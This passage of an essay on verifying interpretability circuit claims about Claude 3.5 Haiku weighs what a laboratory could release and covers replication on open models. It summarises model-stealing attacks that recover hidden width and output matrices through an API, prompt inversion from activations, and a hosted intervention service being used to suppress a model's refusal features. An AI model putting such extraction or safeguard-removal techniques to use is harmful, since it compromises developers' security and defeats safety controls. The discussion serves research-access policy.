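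In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again toward the output, as we'd expect from the Haiku results. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.2 1B and in the model trained without English, where it peaked in layers 5 and 6, so a model doesn't need English as a common language to develop shared features. The pattern was absent in the 4-layer model, which may be too shallow to have separate stages.

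A high score doesn't prove that a feature represents a shared meaning, since a feature for commas might also respond equally to several languages. The researchers' attribution graphs help address this by showing groups of multilingual features contributing to particular answers, such as the four seasons.

The language-switching interventions on open models were less clean than those on Haiku. Removing late features for one language and adding those for another made words in the new language much more likely, but getting exactly the right word usually required changing more features or trying several intervention strengths.

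Hanna and colleagues did a related experiment on Gemma-2-2b. Given a Spanish sentence about which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model normally continued in Spanish. When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their original values, it continued in English but still wrote about basketball. Language and subject are therefore at least partly separate in Gemma too.

These studies support the general claim well, since the pattern appears in models with different sizes and training data. They also fit the subtler Haiku finding that English is the default output language. In the models trained by Harrasse and colleagues, dominant languages had fewer of the very common features that mark a text's language, which suggests that the models need fewer such features to produce those languages. Testing the larger claim that sharing increases with model size would require comparing bigger models, because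 nearly all the models in these studies are tiny.

### Addition and broken geometry

Haiku's addition graph suggests a lookup table for digits, while experiments on open models suggest the helix mentioned earlier.

A helix is a spiral that goes around a circle while moving steadily in one direction. A simple version represents the number $a$ with three coordinates:

$$\left(a,\; \cos\frac{2\pi a}{10},\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{10}\right).$$

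The first coordinate gives the number's size. The other two give its position on a circle with ten steps of 36 degrees, so numbers with the same last digit have the same position. Adding two numbers' angles gives the angle for the last digit of their sum. For 36 + 59, the angles are 6 × 36 = 216 and 9 × 36 = 324 degrees. They add up to 540 degrees, one full turn plus 180, and 180 degrees is the position for 5. This works for every pair of digits, so the model wouldn't need a table.

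Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested whether a helix describes a model's activations for numbers. They fitted a helix to the model's representations of 80% of the numbers, then used it to replace the representations of the other 20%. This preserved the model's behavior better than a standard statistical summary did. When they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the helix no longer worked, so its earlier success wasn't due to flexibility alone. They repeated the main replacement experiment on Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In another test, removing the helix from a layer hurt addition about as much as removing the whole layer.

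These experiments are good evidence that the models store numbers in this form and use it for addition. On their own, they don't show how the models combine two numbers. A model could store 36 and 59 on a helix, read off their last digits and then look up the answer. The helix also didn't fully explain how the models handle other tasks with numbers.

Lindsey and colleagues warn in the joint review that transcoders can "shatter" a helix, because training doesn't reward them for preserving the relationships between a layer's outputs. Suppose a layer's output moves around a circle as the last digit of the sum changes. A transcoder could reproduce it very sparsely with ten features, one for each digit, with only one of them active at a time. But the graph would show ten unrelated features, and a reader couldn't see from it that 5 lies between 4 and 6 on the circle.

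If this happened in Haiku, the table of digits could come from the transcoder rather than from Haiku, even though the graph was right about every individual sum. A transcoder graph of an open model couldn't rule this out, because it could contain the same mistake.

Both explanations involve one calculation for approximate size and another for the last digit, and the Haiku interventions support this division. The explanations differ on what happens within the last-digit calculation. To resolve this, researchers could apply both methods to one open model and examine how its MLP layers combine the two numbers. They would also need to compare many sums.

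### Checking the method against a known circuit

Graphs are hard to judge because nobody usually knows what mechanism they should show. For GPT-2's method of choosing a later year, the mechanism is at least partly known. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced it to MLP layers 8 to 11 and a set of attention heads that bring in information from earlier tokens. When they replaced the activations on all other connections with activations from altered prompts, the model did the task as well as before.

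Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on the same model and made a graph for a prompt about a war that began in 1711. The researchers took the 16 features with the strongest direct effects on each of the ten most likely answers. They then varied the starting year across about 100 prompts and calculated how much each feature promoted or suppressed every possible ending.

The graph seems to point to the right part of the model. Goodfire places its top feature for the answer "18" in layer 8. If the feature numbers follow layer order, as this one suggests, eight of the nine features discussed in the report are in layers 8 and 9, and the other is in layer 7. These layers fit the known circuit well, especially since a CLT feature can also write to later layers.

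The features, however, divide the computation differently from the neurons. One is active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promotes endings from about 10 to 30. Another promotes small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires, yet it ranks 14th of 137 by influence. The feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones also responds before the second half of phrases such as "pros and cons". It may represent opposites in general, which would explain why it appears in a task where it isn't very useful.

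This study is relevant to anyone reading the Haiku graphs because it shows that example texts alone can give a reader too much confidence in a feature's label. Goodfire's top feature promotes large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, but its example texts show it responding before the later of several dates, which would naturally suggest the label "greater than".

### Known names and made-up answers

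The hallucination finding is harder to repeat because it has several parts. According to Lindsey and colleagues, Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default in conversations with a user. When the user asks about a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features and let Haiku respond. If the name is familiar but Haiku lacks the relevant fact, the same suppression can lead it to make up an answer.

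Some experiments on Haiku support this. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about the invented Michael Batkin, Haiku answered with a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. But activating "unknown name" features in the Michael Jordan question didn't make Haiku refuse. Many of the interventions also had to be very strong. The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism, so even a perfect repetition on an open model would leave much unexplained.

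Earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues supports one part of the claim, that recognizing a name matters. Using sparse autoencoders on open Gemma models, they found features that distinguish known from unknown names and showed that these features affect whether a model answers or refuses. This evidence is fairly independent because they used a different tool and different models. It doesn't establish that refusal is the default or that known names work by switching it off.

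An open model with instruction-tuned and base versions would allow a more direct test. Researchers could look for "can't answer" features in the instruction-tuned version and check whether they are active on a wide range of ordinary questions, including ones without names. They could also check whether features for familiar names suppress them, and whether blocking that suppression makes the model refuse questions it can answer. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the default refusal to finetuning, so the base version should lack it and guess when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. If the base version had the same default, that part of the explanation would be wrong for the open model, and we would have some reason to doubt it for Haiku.

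## Deciding what to release with a circuit claim

Testing the "can't answer" mechanism in Haiku itself would require more material from Anthropic, but not necessarily the whole model. A laboratory that makes a claim about a closed model can choose among several levels of access:

| Access | What it adds | What outsiders still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned graphs | Checking labels, supernodes and visible paths | Find pruned paths or recalculate the scores |
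| Complete graph files | Exact scores, rival paths, errors by layer | Trace a prompt the laboratory didn't choose |
| Transcoder weights | Direct weights between any two features | Find out which features are active on a prompt |
| Hosted graph service | Graphs for outsiders' own prompts | Change anything inside the model |
| Hosted interventions | Tests of whether features affect the answer | Train another transcoder or use a different method |
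| Model weights | All of these, plus new transcoders and other methods | Repeat the model's training |

A laboratory doesn't have to go through these in order. It could host a graph service without ever releasing the transcoder's weights, for example.

### What each level adds

#### Complete graph files

A complete file contains every edge into every active feature. If the edges into a feature don't add up to its activation, apart from any bias term, a node is missing or the file contains a mistake. The edges add up even for a bad transcoder, so this check doesn't show that the transcoder is good. More importantly, a complete file lets readers prune the graph themselves, look for competing paths and calculate the replacement score without distortion.

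Unpruned graphs are small enough to publish alongside the pruned ones. Haiku's largest transcoder has an average of 235 active features per token, so a ten-token prompt has about 2,350 feature nodes. Storing a four-byte number for every pair of these nodes takes about 22 MB.

#### Transcoder weights

With the transcoder's weights, an outsider could calculate the part of a virtual weight that runs through the residual stream alone:

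$$V_{st} = \left( \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell} \right)^{\top} W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}.$$

Because this weight doesn't depend on the prompt, a reader could list everything that can directly excite a Texas feature, including features that weren't active on the Dallas prompt. Anthropic's researchers used such weights to find that Haiku's "harmful requests" features receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm, but nobody outside Anthropic can check the list of those inputs.

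Many of these weights never matter, because the two features are never active together. In 18L, Ameisen and colleagues found that this was true even of a significant proportion of the very largest positive weights. To filter them out, they multiply each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the features are active together:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st},$$

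where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens. (TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution.) An outsider can't calculate these averages from the transcoder, so a laboratory that releases the weights should also release the averages, at least for the strongest connections. The correction handles inhibition badly, since a feature that always switches another off is never active at the same time.

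The weights alone aren't enough to make a new graph, because the features take their input from the residual stream, which only the model can produce. An outsider would also lack the attention patterns, the OV matrices and the matrix that converts the final residual stream into scores for output tokens.

The decoders would still help reviewers check one disputed part of the Dallas claim, the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". They show how much each feature writes to later layers, so a reviewer could see whether the shortcut depends on features that write to much later layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a preliminary analysis of two open CLTs, in which features that relied more on their cross-layer decoders tended to resemble individual neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This suggests that some cross-layer connections may not match the original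 model's computation, which is a reason to check the shortcut.

#### Hosted graphs

A hosted service removes selection bias because outsiders choose the prompts. They could compare pairs of prompts, test a label on new texts, and measure how often the method works. If 25 of 100 randomly chosen prompts gave a useful graph, the margin of error would be about 8.5 percentage points. Even with that margin, the sample would be a better basis for judging the method than a collection of successes.

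The compute needed for a graph rises steeply with prompt length. A graph needs about one backward pass through the model for each active feature, or 2,350 for a ten-token prompt. If a backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass over the same ten tokens, the whole graph takes about as much as processing 23,500 tokens. A prompt ten times as long has ten times as many active features, and each pass covers ten times as many tokens, so its graph takes a hundred times as much compute. The service could save money by limiting prompt length or tracing only the most influential features.

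#### Hosted interventions

A hosted intervention service would let outsiders test whether the graph describes Haiku and not just the replacement model. They could choose the steering strength in advance, run controls with unrelated features, and hold the Texas features fixed while removing "Dallas". The service would need to return the probabilities of several answers and let users choose whether to freeze attention patterns.

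Outsiders would have to trust that the service runs the right model and makes the requested changes. They could partly check this by repeating published experiments and by comparing the service's answers when no changes are requested with those from the ordinary API.

#### Model weights

Outsiders who have the model's weights can also train a second transcoder and see whether the same features reappear. This matters because many don't. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports an experiment on one layer of Gemma 3 4B in which pairs of transcoders differed only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 in one had a close match in the other. The matched features activated more often than average, but they accounted for only 13.7% of all feature activations.

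A laboratory can run this test without releasing the model by training two transcoders and marking which features in its published graphs have a match in the second one. This would be expensive for transcoders as large as Haiku's, but a smaller pair would be informative.

Even with Haiku's weights, a claim about why the model learned a mechanism would be hard to test. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that repeating the training also requires the data and the training code.

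### How large the withheld transcoder might be

Haiku's width and number of layers are not public, so we can only estimate the size of its transcoder by inventing them. Suppose the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and the model has 32 layers. Each of the 30 million features then has one encoder vector and, if the features are spread evenly over the layers, an average of 16.5 decoder vectors. The decoders contain

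$$30{,}000{,}000 \times 16.5 \times 4{,}096 \approx 2.0 \times 10^{12}$$

numbers, or about 2 trillion. Other dimensions give very different results:

| Invented width | Invented layers | Numbers in encoders | Numbers in decoders | Storage at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 24 | 61 billion | 0.77 trillion | 1.7 TB |
| 4,096 | 32 | 123 billion | 2.0 trillion | 4.3 TB |
| 8,192 | 64 | 246 billion | 8.0 trillion | 16.5 TB |

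Files this large are inconvenient but possible to share. Running the transcoder would be harder. In the middle case, the encoders alone take up 246 GB, which would require at least four 80 GB chips or a program that loads them in pieces. The decoders are less of a problem because the program only needs those of the active features.

A laboratory could also release a smaller transcoder. Anthropic trained Haiku transcoders with as few as 300,000 features, and one of that size would take up about 43 GB with the same invented dimensions. It would explain less of the model, so the laboratory would have to publish new graphs made with it. The laboratory could also release only the vectors of the features in a published graph, which come to about 143 MB for 1,000 features.

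### Why a laboratory might withhold it

Anthropic doesn't appear to have explained publicly why it withheld the Haiku transcoders. *Circuit Tracing* describes what the researchers shared to help others replicate the work, and Anthropic's announcement of the open-source tools explains why it released those, but neither gives a reason for withholding the transcoders. The reasons below come from other sources or follow from how transcoders work, and may not be Anthropic's.

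#### Exposing the architecture

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that deeper access can help people reverse-engineer a model. Anyone with the transcoder weights could immediately tell the width of the residual stream from the length of an encoder vector, and the number of layers from the number of encoders.

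Some of this information can leak through an ordinary API. A language model multiplies its final hidden state $h$ by a matrix and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. If $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the rows for two tokens, their probabilities satisfy

$$\log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = (w_i - w_j) \cdot h.$$

Each log ratio is therefore a linear function of the hidden state. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses this fact to recover the final hidden state, up to a linear transformation, from the full list of probabilities.

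The same fact reveals the model's width $d$, which is the number of entries in $h$. The log ratios from any number of prompts vary in at most $d$ independent directions, so counting the directions gives $d$. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's ada and babbage models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. For under $20, they also recovered the matrix that produces the output scores, up to symmetries. They found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo too, and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000.

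A similar count would reveal the model's width from a large table of virtual weights, even without the vectors. For target features in a single layer, every entry is the dot product of two vectors of length $d$, the width, so the table has at most $d$ independent rows. A laboratory can prevent this by keeping the number of target features per layer below $d$. Anthropic's public table for 18L has 2,931 features over 17 layers, an average of about 172 per layer, which is probably too few to reveal the width this way.

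#### Exposing the weights

Transcoder weights could also reveal much of what the MLP layers have learned. In the Gemma 3 4B experiment, 78% of the neurons in the layer had a close match among 32,000 transcoder features, and 93% had one among 256,000. A match counted as close if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which is far from an exact copy. The evidence is also mostly about per-layer transcoders, and far fewer of the active features resemble neurons in early layers.

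A transcoder approximates the model's MLP layers. It leaves out the attention layers and the embeddings, so it isn't a working copy of the model. But a competitor could still study it, and the laboratory can't take it back after releasing it. This seems to be the most serious argument for keeping the transcoder's weights private.

Research on older kinds of explanation supports the general concern. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) showed that explanations based on gradients can quickly reveal a model. A gradient measures how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. For a linear model, one gradient is the full list of weights. To make a copy of a small image classifier with 95% accuracy, an attacker needed 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels.

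The virtual weights in an attribution graph are also gradients, so a service that made unlimited graphs would gradually release information about the model. The rate is unknown. Haiku is much larger and more complicated than those classifiers, and each edge is only one number.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to copy models or recover private data. They found that no kind of explanation was always unsafe and no defense always worked. They recommend measuring what an explanation adds to an attack:

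$$\Delta = M(\text{with the explanation}) - M(\text{without it}),$$

where $M$ is the attack's success and everything else stays the same. A laboratory could do this before a release by asking an internal team to copy part of the model, first with API access only and then with the graphs or transcoder as well. If the second attempt does no better, leakage is a weak reason to withhold them.

Oksuz and colleagues also distinguish explanations that a service returns from those that a company releases as a file. Query limits can slow an attack on a service, but they don't help once someone has downloaded a file. This is a reason to host anything that might leak instead of releasing it as a file.

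#### Exposing private text

Activations can reveal the text that produced them. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost always lead to different hidden states. It also describes how to recover a prompt one token at a time, by running the model on each possible next token and keeping the token whose hidden state matches.

A service that graphs outsiders' own prompts doesn't risk revealing private text through activations, since the users already know the text. A laboratory would run that risk if it released activations from customers' conversations or added a secret system prompt to each request. The example texts used to illustrate features are an even more direct risk, because readers see the text itself. Anthropic avoided this by illustrating Haiku's features with public datasets, though this made some features harder to interpret.

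A transcoder might also contain traces of its training data. Oksuz and colleagues cite one study of whether a released explanatory model reveals which records were in the training set, but the type of model studied was much simpler than a CLT. A laboratory that trained a transcoder partly on private finetuning data would have to test for such leaks itself.

#### Misuse

Someone who can intervene on a model could suppress the features that make it refuse harmful requests. A hosted intervention service would create this risk. Transcoder weights alone would create it only if someone also stole the model, because users of a closed model cannot add a vector to its residual stream.

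One defense is to remove dangerous features, but it's hard to decide which ones are dangerous. Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from its sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B and about 3.5% from the one for Llama 3.3 70B because it considered them harmful. Removing features from a transcoder would also damage its graphs, since whatever the missing features explained would become part of the error nodes. For circuit research, it would be better to keep the features visible and block interventions on some of them.

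Releasing the model's weights carries a greater risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists controls a developer has over a hosted model, such as monitoring use, revoking access and updating safeguards. None of these work on a downloaded copy, which anyone can finetune to remove the safeguards. A circuit claim alone would rarely justify releasing a model that the developer considers dangerous.

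#### Cost

Charnock and colleagues point out that outside access takes staff time, both to support the researchers and to maintain security. Staff time may matter more than storage or computing. A company that releases a transcoder has to document it, answer questions and write software that works outside its own systems.

These are reasonable concerns, but withholding has drawbacks too. Without the transcoder or a hosted service, outsiders can't study the roughly three quarters of prompts for which the Haiku graphs gave no satisfying insight. They can't tell whether those failures are harmless gaps or misleading answers. A mistake in a published circuit could also go unnoticed for years.

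### What laboratories have released

In 2024, Anthropic published features from Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI published features from GPT-4, both closed models. OpenAI found 16 million features and released code and a paper, as the programmer Simon Willison reported at the time. Readers could browse example texts for both models but couldn't download the sparse autoencoders for either one. OpenAI released autoencoders only for the much smaller GPT-2. The Haiku graphs went further by showing how features interact.

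Google instead made its tools for open models. To build Gemma Scope 2, it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than 1 trillion parameters in total, according to a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability Team. In the middle case above, Haiku's transcoder would be about twice as large as this collection, so size alone wouldn't prevent a large company from releasing it. But Google risked less by releasing its tools, since the weights of Gemma 3 were already public.

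Goodfire did something similar on a smaller scale when it released the sparse autoencoders behind its commercial steering service, in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. A company can therefore sell access to an interpretability tool and still publish the part that researchers need to check it.

OpenAI later released a complete research model, a small one that writes Python code. Most of its weights are zero, which should make its circuits easier to follow. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues announced a Neuronpedia viewer for the model and warned that the work wasn't fully validated. Two outside researchers were already studying the model one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, measured how the predictions changed on many texts, and tried to write a short program that predicts when the weight matters. This is a much stricter test than judging whether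 a label fits some examples.

Anthropic could do the same with 18L, which isn't a commercial product and is the source of most measurements of the method's accuracy. If Anthropic released 18L and its transcoders, outsiders could repeat the tests behind the 50% token match and the 0.72 correlation and see where the method fails. This would show how far to trust the method, though it wouldn't verify any Haiku circuit. 18L may share design choices or training data with Claude, which would be a reason for caution about releasing it.

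Anthropic has also favored tools in its more recent releases. Its attention-head viewer, *headvis*, comes with interface code and an exact description of the data it needs, but no model data. Users have to supply their own model, and those who want to break attention down into features also need their own sparse dictionary. After Anthropic published a paper on emotion concepts in 2026, an outside researcher made a draft replication on six open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Like the Gemma experiments on the Dallas prompt, this tests whether the finding generalizes, but not whether it is true of Claude.

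### Access for selected researchers

A laboratory can also give a few outsiders more access than it gives the public. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels for tests of dangerous capabilities:

1. **Black-box access:** evaluators can only send prompts and read the outputs.
2. **Grey-box access:** they can see some internal information, such as activations or token probabilities.
3. **White-box access:** they can use all activations and gradients, and can finetune the model.

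The laboratory can provide white-box access without giving anyone a copy of the weights. It can run the model itself and offer the necessary operations through an API, with temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements. Hosted graphs and interventions would fit this arrangement well. Secure enclaves, which run programs in a protected part of a computer, might eventually reduce the need for trust, but Charnock and colleagues think such tools must first become more efficient and easier to use.

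*Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests two other arrangements for models too risky to release openly. Approved researchers could download the weights, or work in a closed environment without seeing the weights directly. For circuit claims, the closed environment is usually enough if researchers can bring their own code and aren't limited to the tests the laboratory thought of.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to model internals as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. Outside evaluators are also often short of time. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside groups had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Designing controls for a circuit claim and running them on many prompts could easily take longer.

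Circuit claims don't have to meet a release deadline, so there is less reason to hurry the researchers, but the model has to remain available. Charnock and colleagues consider continued access to the same version important for replication, and Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Haiku less than 11 months after publishing its circuits. A laboratory that publishes claims about a commercial model could promise to keep that version available to researchers for several years, even if customers lose access.

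### Matching the release to the claim

A laboratory has little excuse for leaving out useful material that takes little effort to release and reveals almost nothing about the model. It could publish the results of every intervention it tried, including the strengths and layers that didn't work, its predictions and the date it made them, and a random sample of prompts with the failures included.

Beyond that, the right release depends on the claim:

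| Claim | What a reviewer should ask for |
|---|---|
| These features form a path on this prompt | The complete graph file |
| The path affects the model's answer | Full intervention results, and hosted interventions if the claim is important |
| The model uses this mechanism on most prompts of this kind | A hosted graph service, or graphs for prompts that outsiders chose |
| These features are real units of the model | A second transcoder, or white-box access for an outside group |
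| The model has no dangerous mechanism of this kind | White-box access for an outside group, with time to try other methods |

Checking the claim about a dangerous mechanism requires the most access because a transcoder may lack the relevant features. If a company uses such a claim to justify deploying a model, a reviewer should be reluctant to accept graphs that the company selected.

For Haiku, the most useful next step would be a hosted service where approved researchers could make graphs and intervene on features. They could then test the published circuits directly without Anthropic releasing the transcoder or the model. Anthropic still has Haiku's weights, so it could set this up even though the model is retired. If it isn't willing to, it could at least publish the complete files for the existing graphs.
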